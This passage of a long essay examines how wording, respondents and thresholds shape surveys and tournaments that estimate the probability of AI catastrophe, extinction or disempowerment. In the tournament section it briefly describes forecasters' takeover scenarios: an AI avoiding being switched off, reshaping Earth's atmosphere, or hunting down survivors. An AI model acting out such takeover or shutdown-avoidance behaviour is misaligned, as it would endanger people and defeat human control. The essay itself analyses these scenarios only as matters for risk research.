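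Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism or saying what the AI could do and when. Respondents did each have to imagine their own scenario, which is one reason the answers are hard to interpret. But more detail wouldn't necessarily have lowered the estimates, since the version of the question that comes closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, drew the highest answers.

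Other critics questioned the survey's funding and its respondents. AI Impacts gets money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk from AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please funders. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does with emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, and she pointed out that the six venues include neither of the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. They have no comparable finding about the ethics conferences. Expanding the survey from two venues to six barely changed the results,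 but the four added venues were other general AI conferences and a machine-learning journal.

The most damaging possibility is that people who already fear AI were keener to respond. AI Impacts has several replies:

- Few people dropped out once they had started. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.
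- Only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.
- Just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all AI safety specialists, who give higher figures in surveys of their own, should be in that group.
- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everybody else.

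The last of these is the best evidence, and makes it very unlikely that a crowd of worried specialists produced the 5%. It does less to rule out the opposite bias, where people who find the subject silly stay away. Dietterich, for example, read the questions and left. AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey why they had declined, but only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

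On the five-outcome question, 42% of respondents, or about 6% of everyone contacted, put less than 5% on the worst outcome. For the median of the whole group to fall below 5%, a little over 51% of the people who didn't respond would need to think the same. That difference of nine or ten points between responders and non-responders is not outlandish when 85% of people didn't respond, so the exact figure of 5% is less certain than the replies suggest. It is more certain that a large share of AI researchers, quite possibly around half, give a catastrophe of this sort a probability of around 5% or more.

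A more self-selected audience gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the broad extinction question for attendees of an AI event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The organisers also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later, so self-selection is only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

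Surveys that asked other questions have produced the opposite headline. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's article on a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The finding could still be right, but such a low rate makes self-selection an even greater concern.

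Grace also addresses the suspicion that people write 5% when they mean something minuscule. An experiment gave this some support, as members of the public gave far lower figures when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it assumes that respondents had a definite number in mind before they saw the answer box.

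### Tasks and occupations

The same survey contains a much larger gap between two wordings, this time in forecast dates. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Both questions were about what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

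Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and going through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to.

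VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* based its headline on the earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap between the two dates as a framing effect, but misdescribes the question behind the earlier one as being about machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The respondents read about machines that beat human workers at every task. The misdescribed version would be a lower bar than full automation, so a later date for full automation would be unsurprising.

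The two wordings gave forecasts of 24 and 93 years from 2023, nearly a fourfold difference. On the catastrophe questions, the highest mean was only double the lowest, though years and probabilities aren't really comparable. A smaller change to the task question shows the effect of framing more clearly, because the definition of the event stayed the same. Half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for years set by the survey. The 50% point was 17 years away in one group and 34 in the other.

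## Surveys of AI safety researchers and the loss of future value

Most of the people AI Impacts surveyed don't specialise in AI risk. Specialists tend to give higher figures, but surveys of them have used different questions, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the wording. In one of these surveys, respondents judged only whether the future would be much worse than it could have been, and the question didn't mention death or loss of control.

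### The 2021 survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to forward the survey to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. Forty-four people answered, or about 38%. No respondent listed DeepMind as their affiliation, and 17 listed no affiliation.

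Both questions were about the chance, with no deadline, that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". They differed only in the cause, which was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in Question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in Question 2.

The median answer was 20% for question 1 and 30% for question 2, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the answers that Bensinger published with comments, the lowest pair was 1.9% and 2%, and the highest was 98% and 96%. One person gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%.

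Answers varied widely by employer. On question 2, the MIRI respondents averaged 80% and the OpenAI respondents about 21%. Excluding the MIRI respondents and those who gave no affiliation lowers the mean from about 40% to 28%, but the median only from 30% to 26%.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like question 1. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, when he first made the prediction, and partly to the prediction having been doubtful.

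### Worse than which future?

To say that a future is worse than it could have been, you need another future to compare it with. In the notes for question 1, Bensinger described a world much like ours, except that civilisation makes a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated brains, who get 200 years of subjective time to work on the problem before human-level AI arrives.

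So a respondent could think disaster almost certain and still give a low answer to question 1, if they thought technical research couldn't prevent it. One respondent answered 20% to question 1 and 90% to question 2 because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 50% to question 1, had ignored the simulated brains and imagined alignment research that was only "much better" than today's. Question 2 didn't specify a world to compare against, and one respondent asked which one to use.

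Several people said how much their answer would change if they read the question differently:

- One person's 50% on question 2 would drop to about 15%. Read literally, the question seemed to include futures that fall short because nobody ever builds very advanced AI.
- Another's 56% on question 2 would drop to 38%. They had taken "not doing what the people deploying them wanted" to mean doing something bad for the future, but the people deploying an AI may want bad things, in which case disobedience could help.
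- A third person's 15% on question 1 would rise to about 30% if the research included building the AI, and not just handing a blueprint to whoever does build it.

One person's answer falls by more than a factor of three, from 50% to 15%, even though what they expect to happen hasn't changed.

The word "drastically" was also ambiguous. One respondent pointed out that a future "drastically less" good than it could have been might be a destroyed world, or one far better than the present but still far short of the best possible. They answered 20% to both questions as a sort of compromise between the two readings, so the figure isn't their probability for either.

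### The 2026 survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

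This wording avoids the comparison with a better world, but respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived, which excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to successors who share many of them. A third wouldn't count an outcome as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a large influence on what happened, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around", though if no humans were around, the first half of the question would presumably apply. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

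The 25% figure combines answers from respondents who counted every permanent loss of control with answers from those who counted only the bad ones, so it is not the median probability of a bad future.

Comparing the two surveys does not show whether safety researchers have become more worried, because the direction of change depends on which earlier question is used as the starting point. The median rose from 20% to 25% if the starting point is question 1, but fell from 30% to 25% if it is question 2. The means also rose from question 1 and fell from question 2.

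| | 2021, question 1 | 2021, question 2 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | The same | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little technical safety research | AI not doing what its deployers wanted | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Respondents | 44 | 44 | 59 |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | About 30% | About 40% | 34% |

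The 2026 question doesn't mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of other risks, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Including every cause should raise the figure, while the 2100 deadline should lower it. Including disempowerment could raise or lower it, depending on whether the respondent thinks disempowerment ruins the future. Someone whose views hadn't changed since 2021 could therefore have given a higher, lower or identical number in 2026.

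The respondents also differed. Those in 2021 were mainly researchers at a handful of organisations, while those in 2026 were people invited to a summit. One critic guessed that the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers warned that people who work on these risks have usually already decided that the risks are serious.

An earlier survey gives some evidence of how much such differences can matter. Less than a year before Bensinger's survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 people from an overlapping community for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition included misuse of AI as well as AI that doesn't do what people want, so their median should have been higher than the one for Bensinger's question 2, but it was 10% against his 30%. Only one of their respondents named MIRI as an employer, compared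 with five of his. They also offered a list of percentages to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Since the medians of two surveys taken months apart can differ by 20 points, a 5-point difference between 2021 and 2026 is not evidence of a trend.

### Expected fraction of value lost

One reader of the 2021 results suggested replacing the question about "drastically less" with one about what fraction of the future's value would be lost in expectation. Paul Christiano already thought this way. When Filan (2021) asked him on the podcast AXRP whether he used the common definition of existential risk, Christiano said he drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

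That figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. He told Filan that if he knew people would fail at it as badly as possible, he would put the loss slightly below 100%, because the result probably wouldn't be as bad as a barren Earth. Christiano's "10 to 20%" from the Bankless podcast in 2023 is a similar number, but it is the probability of a takeover that kills many or most people, whereas this figure is the expected loss of potential from every degree of misalignment.

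The expected fraction of value lost is the sum, over outcomes that exclude each other and together cover everything, of probability times share lost:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \, s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of the future's possible value lost if it happens.

Nadia and Piet are two more invented forecasters. Nadia thinks there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything of value and a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. Piet thinks there is a 50% chance that AI leads to a future a fifth less valuable than it could have been, perhaps because mediocre institutions become permanent, and a 50% chance that nothing goes wrong. Both forecasts imply an expected loss of 10% of the future's potential value (0.1 × 100% for Nadia and 0.5 × 20% for Piet).

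Now ask each of them for the probability of a "drastic" loss.

| | Expected loss | P(doom) if a loss of 10% is drastic | P(doom) if only a loss of more than half is drastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Piet | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Piet is either five times as worried as Nadia or not worried at all, and he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

People in the field disagree this much about the threshold. In the discussion of his survey, Bensinger said that losing 10% of humanity's potential would count as an existential catastrophe. Other readers pointed out that Toby Ord's definition is much stricter, requiring that most of that potential be gone and very little remain. Piet's p(doom) is 50% by Bensinger's standard and zero by Ord's. The fraction α in Greaves's definition leaves room for the same disagreement. The survey gave no threshold. Bensinger left it vague on purpose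 because he thought many AI catastrophes would destroy 98% or more of the future's value, in which case it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%.

This reason is defensible if the future really is close to all or nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, uses the term Dichotomy for the assumption that likely futures cluster around very low or very high value, with little in between, and that nothing we do can move them out of the clusters. If $s_i$ is always near 0 or near 1, the expected loss nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, and any threshold in the gap gives the same probability.

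Nick Bostrom has offered a reason to believe something like this: civilisations above a certain standard might all drift towards the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such convergence is unlikely. A dictator with permanent control of the world could use it for almost anything, good, bad or middling. If several groups with different values divided up the resources of the future, the result could easily be middling. These seem like good objections. They make it risky to assume that respondents had ruled out middling futures, though they don't show that such futures are likely. At least some of Bensinger's respondents hadn't ruled them out.

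Without Dichotomy, a choice can lower p(doom) and raise the expected loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but doing so permanently increases authoritarian control and makes all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If these are the only two things at stake, forming the world government lowers p(doom) from 1% to zero but raises the expected loss from 1% to 5%.

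Expected loss can hide differences between forecasts. Nadia's and Piet's forecasts both come to 10%, but Nadia's includes a one in ten chance that everybody dies, which most people alive today would consider much worse than Piet's. Calculating expected loss also requires judging how bad each outcome is. The share lost could exceed 100% if the future contained so much suffering that it was worse than no future at all.

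The size of the loss also depends on what counts as 100%. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of a series, separates "surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which means how good the future is if humanity survives. For illustration, the essay supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but that the future will then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. If a future without survival is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%, and the expected loss is 92%. Only 20 points of that loss come from failing to survive, while the other 72 come from futures in which humanity survives but falls short of the best feasible outcome, which most people wouldn't call doom.

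A person who accepted these numbers could truthfully report both a p(doom) of 20% and an expected loss of 92%. Christiano's much lower figure is consistent with this because it covers only the loss from misaligned AI, and he said that misaligned AI accounts for a minority of the ways humanity will fall short of its potential.

### Keeping the Solar System

"Surviving" here means more than staying alive. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) pairs survival with not being "permanently disempowered by some valueless AIs". *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise counts a future of almost no value as an existential catastrophe even if the misaligned superintelligence that creates it conserves humans, as we have conserved giant pandas.

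A future in which humans do quite well is harder to classify. A post on LessWrong considered one in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and take the rest of the reachable universe, about 4 billion galaxies. Many people wouldn't call this doom, since nobody has to die and life could be very good. But humanity would permanently lose nearly all of the resources it might have had, and the post argued that this clearly falls under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Someone could therefore put p(doom) at 20% and the probability of existential catastrophe at 90–98%.

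The post also accused some people of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a more defensible one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that existential risk is low, and the defensible one is that p(doom) is low. The evidence for this accusation is thin. The post named only one example, Ben Mann of Anthropic, who had put his "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview, and it acknowledged that he might have meant extinction. Many people use the term that way, including several commenters on the post.

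The size of the disagreement depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction, 70% to humanity keeping only the Solar System, and 10% to humanity keeping the galaxies. Their probability of extinction is 20%, and their probability of existential catastrophe, as the post reads Bostrom, is 90%. If $s$ is the share of value lost when humanity keeps only the Solar System, their expected loss is

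$$L = 0.2 + 0.7\,s.$$

If twice the resources means twice the value, $s$ is practically 1, because the Solar System is a vanishingly small part of 4 billion galaxies. The expected loss is then 90%. If a few billion people living wonderful lives already achieve most of the possible value, $s$ might be 0.1, which makes the expected loss 27%.

The lower figure fits common sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with very little suffering among other beings, and says this seems to contain a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But Forethought suggests that the gap between such a utopia and the best feasible future might be far larger than the gap between the utopia and today's world.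 Two people who agree on all three probabilities can therefore give figures 63 points apart.

Critics of the post mostly sided with common sense. One called it absurd to group the violent death of everybody with the loss of resources that nobody has now. This critic said that people judge the future from their present circumstances, and that the prospect of their lives getting much worse terrifies them. The post's author replied that humanity is the only intelligent life known to be in a position to use those galaxies, and that there is no good reason to give them up. The critic also objected to the word "existential", arguing that an existential war threatens to destroy a country, not to limit its growth.

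That objection is a reasonable point about English, but it doesn't settle what a forecaster should measure. Another commenter accepted the concept but wanted a higher threshold. This commenter argued that a future that achieved 1% of humanity's potential would still be unbelievably good, and reserved "existential catastrophe" for losses above about 99.999%. The commenter also suggested replacing percentages with a fixed unit, the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024. A future worth less than a thousand such units would count as a very bad outcome, whatever the theoretical maximum. Forecasters would then not have to guess how good the best possible future is, though they would still have to say how much a life is worth.

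The post's author agreed that people who say "doom" rarely mean a slight permanent disempowerment, but made no such concession about the Solar System case, which involves a far greater loss.

Another objection is that the post assumes that whatever the AI systems do with the galaxies is worth nothing. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI systems that humans build. One commenter thought that AI would probably look after the universe better than people would, and so worried about doom but not about existential risk in the post's sense. Another argued that an AI willing to leave humans the Solar System must have at least partly human values, and would probably do something worthwhile elsewhere. If most people who accept the Solar System outcome are picturing an AI like that, their view may have little to do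 with how much of the universe humanity gets. The second commenter guessed that most of them would call the outcome doom if the AI turned the rest of the universe into paperclips.

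## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: catastrophe and extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of the harm that AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers might do by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It asked about numbers of deaths and survivors, so forecasters did not have to decide how large a loss of value would count. The participants were experts on those dangers and superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics.

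The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the preparations to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of AI risk covered everything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. They chose two outcomes:

- Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years.
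- Extinction: the human population falls below 5,000.

In a world of 8 billion people, the threshold for catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, and the threshold for extinction is fewer than one person in 1.6 million left alive. Possibly nothing in recorded history would meet even the catastrophe threshold. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

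### Four stages and an unusual score

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives those two numbers the other way round, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, and the tournament's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of them on AI.

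Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts, and there were prizes for good reasons.

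Accuracy was harder to reward because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, and could not pay anyone after human extinction. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Tetlock (2022) had proposed the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for subjects where feedback on accuracy comes slowly or never.

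The idea is that if everybody is looking for the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is to find it yourself. This fails when someone thinks the others are wrong. A participant who put the risk at 30%, but knew that most superforecasters would say less than 1%, would score well by predicting that they would say less than 1%, whatever AI went on to do.

### The forecasts for AI

These are the median forecasts, with the ratio between the two outcomes added.

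| Group | What AI causes | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe ÷ extinction | | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe ÷ extinction | | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

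If any extinction caused by AI would kill more than 10% of people within five years, dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the share of AI catastrophes that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. For forecasts to 2100, that share is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The two groups therefore roughly agree on how often an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, but they disagree about whether one will happen at all, which the experts consider almost six times as likely as the superforecasters do.

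By 2030 the shares are much smaller, 1% for the superforecasters and about 6% for the experts. A plausible reason is that near-future AI could kill huge numbers of people only as a weapon or through an accident, for example by helping terrorists make a pathogen or contributing to a nuclear war. Either could kill hundreds of millions but would be unlikely to reach every remote island. Killing everyone would take a far more capable system. The dates fit this explanation. According to Karger, the experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts' ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk falls to 4.5 by 2050 and barely changes after that, while the superforecasters' ratio is still 24 in 2050 and falls substantially later.

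This reading is speculative, because dividing one median by another can mislead. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 30%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.3% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.3%, a ratio of about 7, but two of the three forecasters think catastrophe is 100 times as likely as extinction. Deadlines also affect the ratio, since an AI that began killing people in 2029 would have little time to kill the rest before the end of 2030. The estimate of 0.0001%, or one in a million, is probably not a careful one. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and in the tournament's survey of the public, the small probabilities people gave depended heavily on how the question was asked.

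Whether nuclear weapons or AI ranks as the greater danger can depend on the outcome being forecast. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. They therefore considered a nuclear catastrophe 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, a ratio ten times the one for AI. Alexander suggests that the ratios differ because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

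Whether the experts and superforecasters disagree more about extinction or catastrophe also depends on whether you compare ratios or percentage points. The experts' figure for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', compared with nearly six times for catastrophe. But the gap in percentage points is larger for catastrophe, at about 10 points compared with 2.6.

### Whose numbers to believe

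Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, despite months of argument and rewards for persuasion.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The gap was much smaller for catastrophe, where the high-scoring superforecasters' median was 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters. The high scorers' median for catastrophe was therefore about 21 times their median for extinction.

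The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting AI. There is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but none for forecasts about 2100. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Low estimates may also have led to high scores, rather than the reverse. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

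The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the shorter-range questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which is when it happened. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is some reason to prefer their dates for advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people such an AI would kill.

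The expert figures come from about 30 people, who were not a random sample of AI researchers. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts in all fields had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, and one reader of the results noticed that four of them were 5%, which may have pulled answers towards that number. The superforecasters' work was not always careful either. One participant remembered people who had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

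### Killing many people and killing everyone

The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar collected, support the idea that the 5,000 threshold itself lowered the estimates. One team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against extinction from AI. Another team wrote that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. A single tribe that isolated itself completely could survive the worst imaginable bioweapon.

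Several teams also doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill people in remote places. They argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to worry about villagers in Papua New Guinea, and that one seeking raw materials would be unlikely to search every small island for human bodies. One team compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would presumably not bother to exterminate. Others expected the world's armed forces to fight back while the AI was still trying to gain control of mines and factories, or thought that an AI would look for resources in space, where there are far more.

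Participants with higher estimates replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of. They also described ways everyone might die without the AI pursuing anyone. An AI might lower the oxygen level in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. It might turn all the matter on Earth into computing hardware. Several AI systems might fight over the future and wipe out humanity as a by-product.

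The arguments that remote peoples would survive are good if an AI has to find its victims, or kills only those who threaten it. They fail if the planet itself becomes uninhabitable, since people in the Sahara also need oxygen. The ratio between a forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and extinction should therefore depend largely on whether they expect AI systems to fight humans or to rebuild the Earth without regard for them. It should also depend on the forecast's deadline, since changing an atmosphere may take even a very capable machine a long time.

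Under the tournament's definitions, an AI that killed everyone except ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes would have caused a catastrophe but not extinction.

### Outcomes that count as neither

Karger described catastrophe and extinction as two types of existential catastrophe, but these categories leave out much of what that term usually covers, most clearly an AI takeover in which few people die. If Mara and Joel had entered the tournament, both would have answered 23% for catastrophe and 5% for extinction. Their answers would not have included the 25% they each give to a permanent loss of control with few or no deaths.

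One commenter on Hadshar's post asked what the forecasters would have said about existential risk, and supposed that the figure would lie between their figures for catastrophe and extinction. It could be higher than both, as Mara and Joel's figure of 40% is. A forecaster impressed by the arguments about the Sahara might likewise think extinction very unlikely and disempowerment quite likely.

The tournament's questions also leave out slow decline. If humans lost control of their future in 2040 and had so few children that the population shrank by 1% a year, it would still be more than half its former size in 2100. Neither question would count this, even if the decline could never be reversed. Wars and famines caused by AI could also kill too slowly to count. If they killed a third of humanity evenly over thirty years, the toll in each five-year period would be under 6% of the original population.

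According to a guess in the reply to the commenter, the organisers chose these outcomes because they are easier to define precisely, so that two people can agree on whether they have happened. It is much easier to establish that 800 million people have died than that humanity has permanently lost control of its future. But this choice limits what the results can be compared with. Alexander compared the tournament's 1% and 6% for extinction from all causes with Toby Ord's "16% total chance of extinction by 2100", and put the difference at 16 times and 2.5 times. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, a broader outcome, and runs to 2120. The broader definition and the extra twenty years account for some of the difference, though nobody can tell how much.

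The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them about a wider set of outcomes. These included extinction and cases where AI at least halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing, so a takeover that killed no one would still not have counted.

### The question again in 2026

The institute now also runs repeated surveys through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel is much larger than the tournament's group of AI experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers.

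Wave 9, open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, again included questions about mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers but not the number of respondents. One question was about a global catastrophe from any source, and another was about a catastrophe on the same scale "directly caused by AI". The threshold in both was the death of more than 10% of "the people alive at the start of ..." before the period ends. Read literally, this threshold is somewhat easier to reach than it looks, because about 4% of the world's population dies of ordinary causes in any five years.

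Respondents answered for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) quotes Wave 9 figures without mentioning a scenario.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
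|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, no scenario mentioned | 0.3% | 2% | not quoted |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 row with no scenario is the better comparison with 2022, because both sets of estimates are unconditional. The rapid-progress figures are similar to those from 2022, but they assume rapid progress. With no scenario, the 2030 estimate is almost the same as in 2022, although only about four and a half years remained instead of eight. The 2050 estimate is less than half the 2022 one, and the shorter period explains little of the drop, because at a constant yearly risk, 5% from late 2022 would become about 4.3% from mid-2026.

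The panel's lower risk estimates for 2050 more likely reflect a different set of experts than a drop in concern, since AI had just progressed faster than expected. The 2022 group was small and had close ties to effective altruism, while the panel includes many economists and people from industry. The 2022 figures also came after months of discussion in teams, and the later ones from a survey that was open for about three weeks. Asking the same people again would better test whether opinions had changed. The institute did this on a small scale in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the few participants it called back mostly kept their forecasts.

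Wave 9 also measured how much of the catastrophic risk experts attributed to AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share by dividing each respondent's AI estimate by their estimate for any cause and taking the median, which avoids the problem with dividing medians. The share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. The same calculation for catastrophe and extinction would show whether the tournament's ratios reflect what individual forecasters believed. The published highlights of Wave 9 contain no figure for extinction, so they can't be used to update those ratios.

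Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts when the threshold for harm was much lower. Asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had given a far lower probability than experts that AI would kill 10% of humanity. They evidently think AI is likely to cause harm but doubt that the harm will grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

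Although the Forecasting Research Institute defined its own terms carefully, in the post that quotes the 0.3% and 2% it contrasts them with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline when he gave that figure.

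## Percentages and odds

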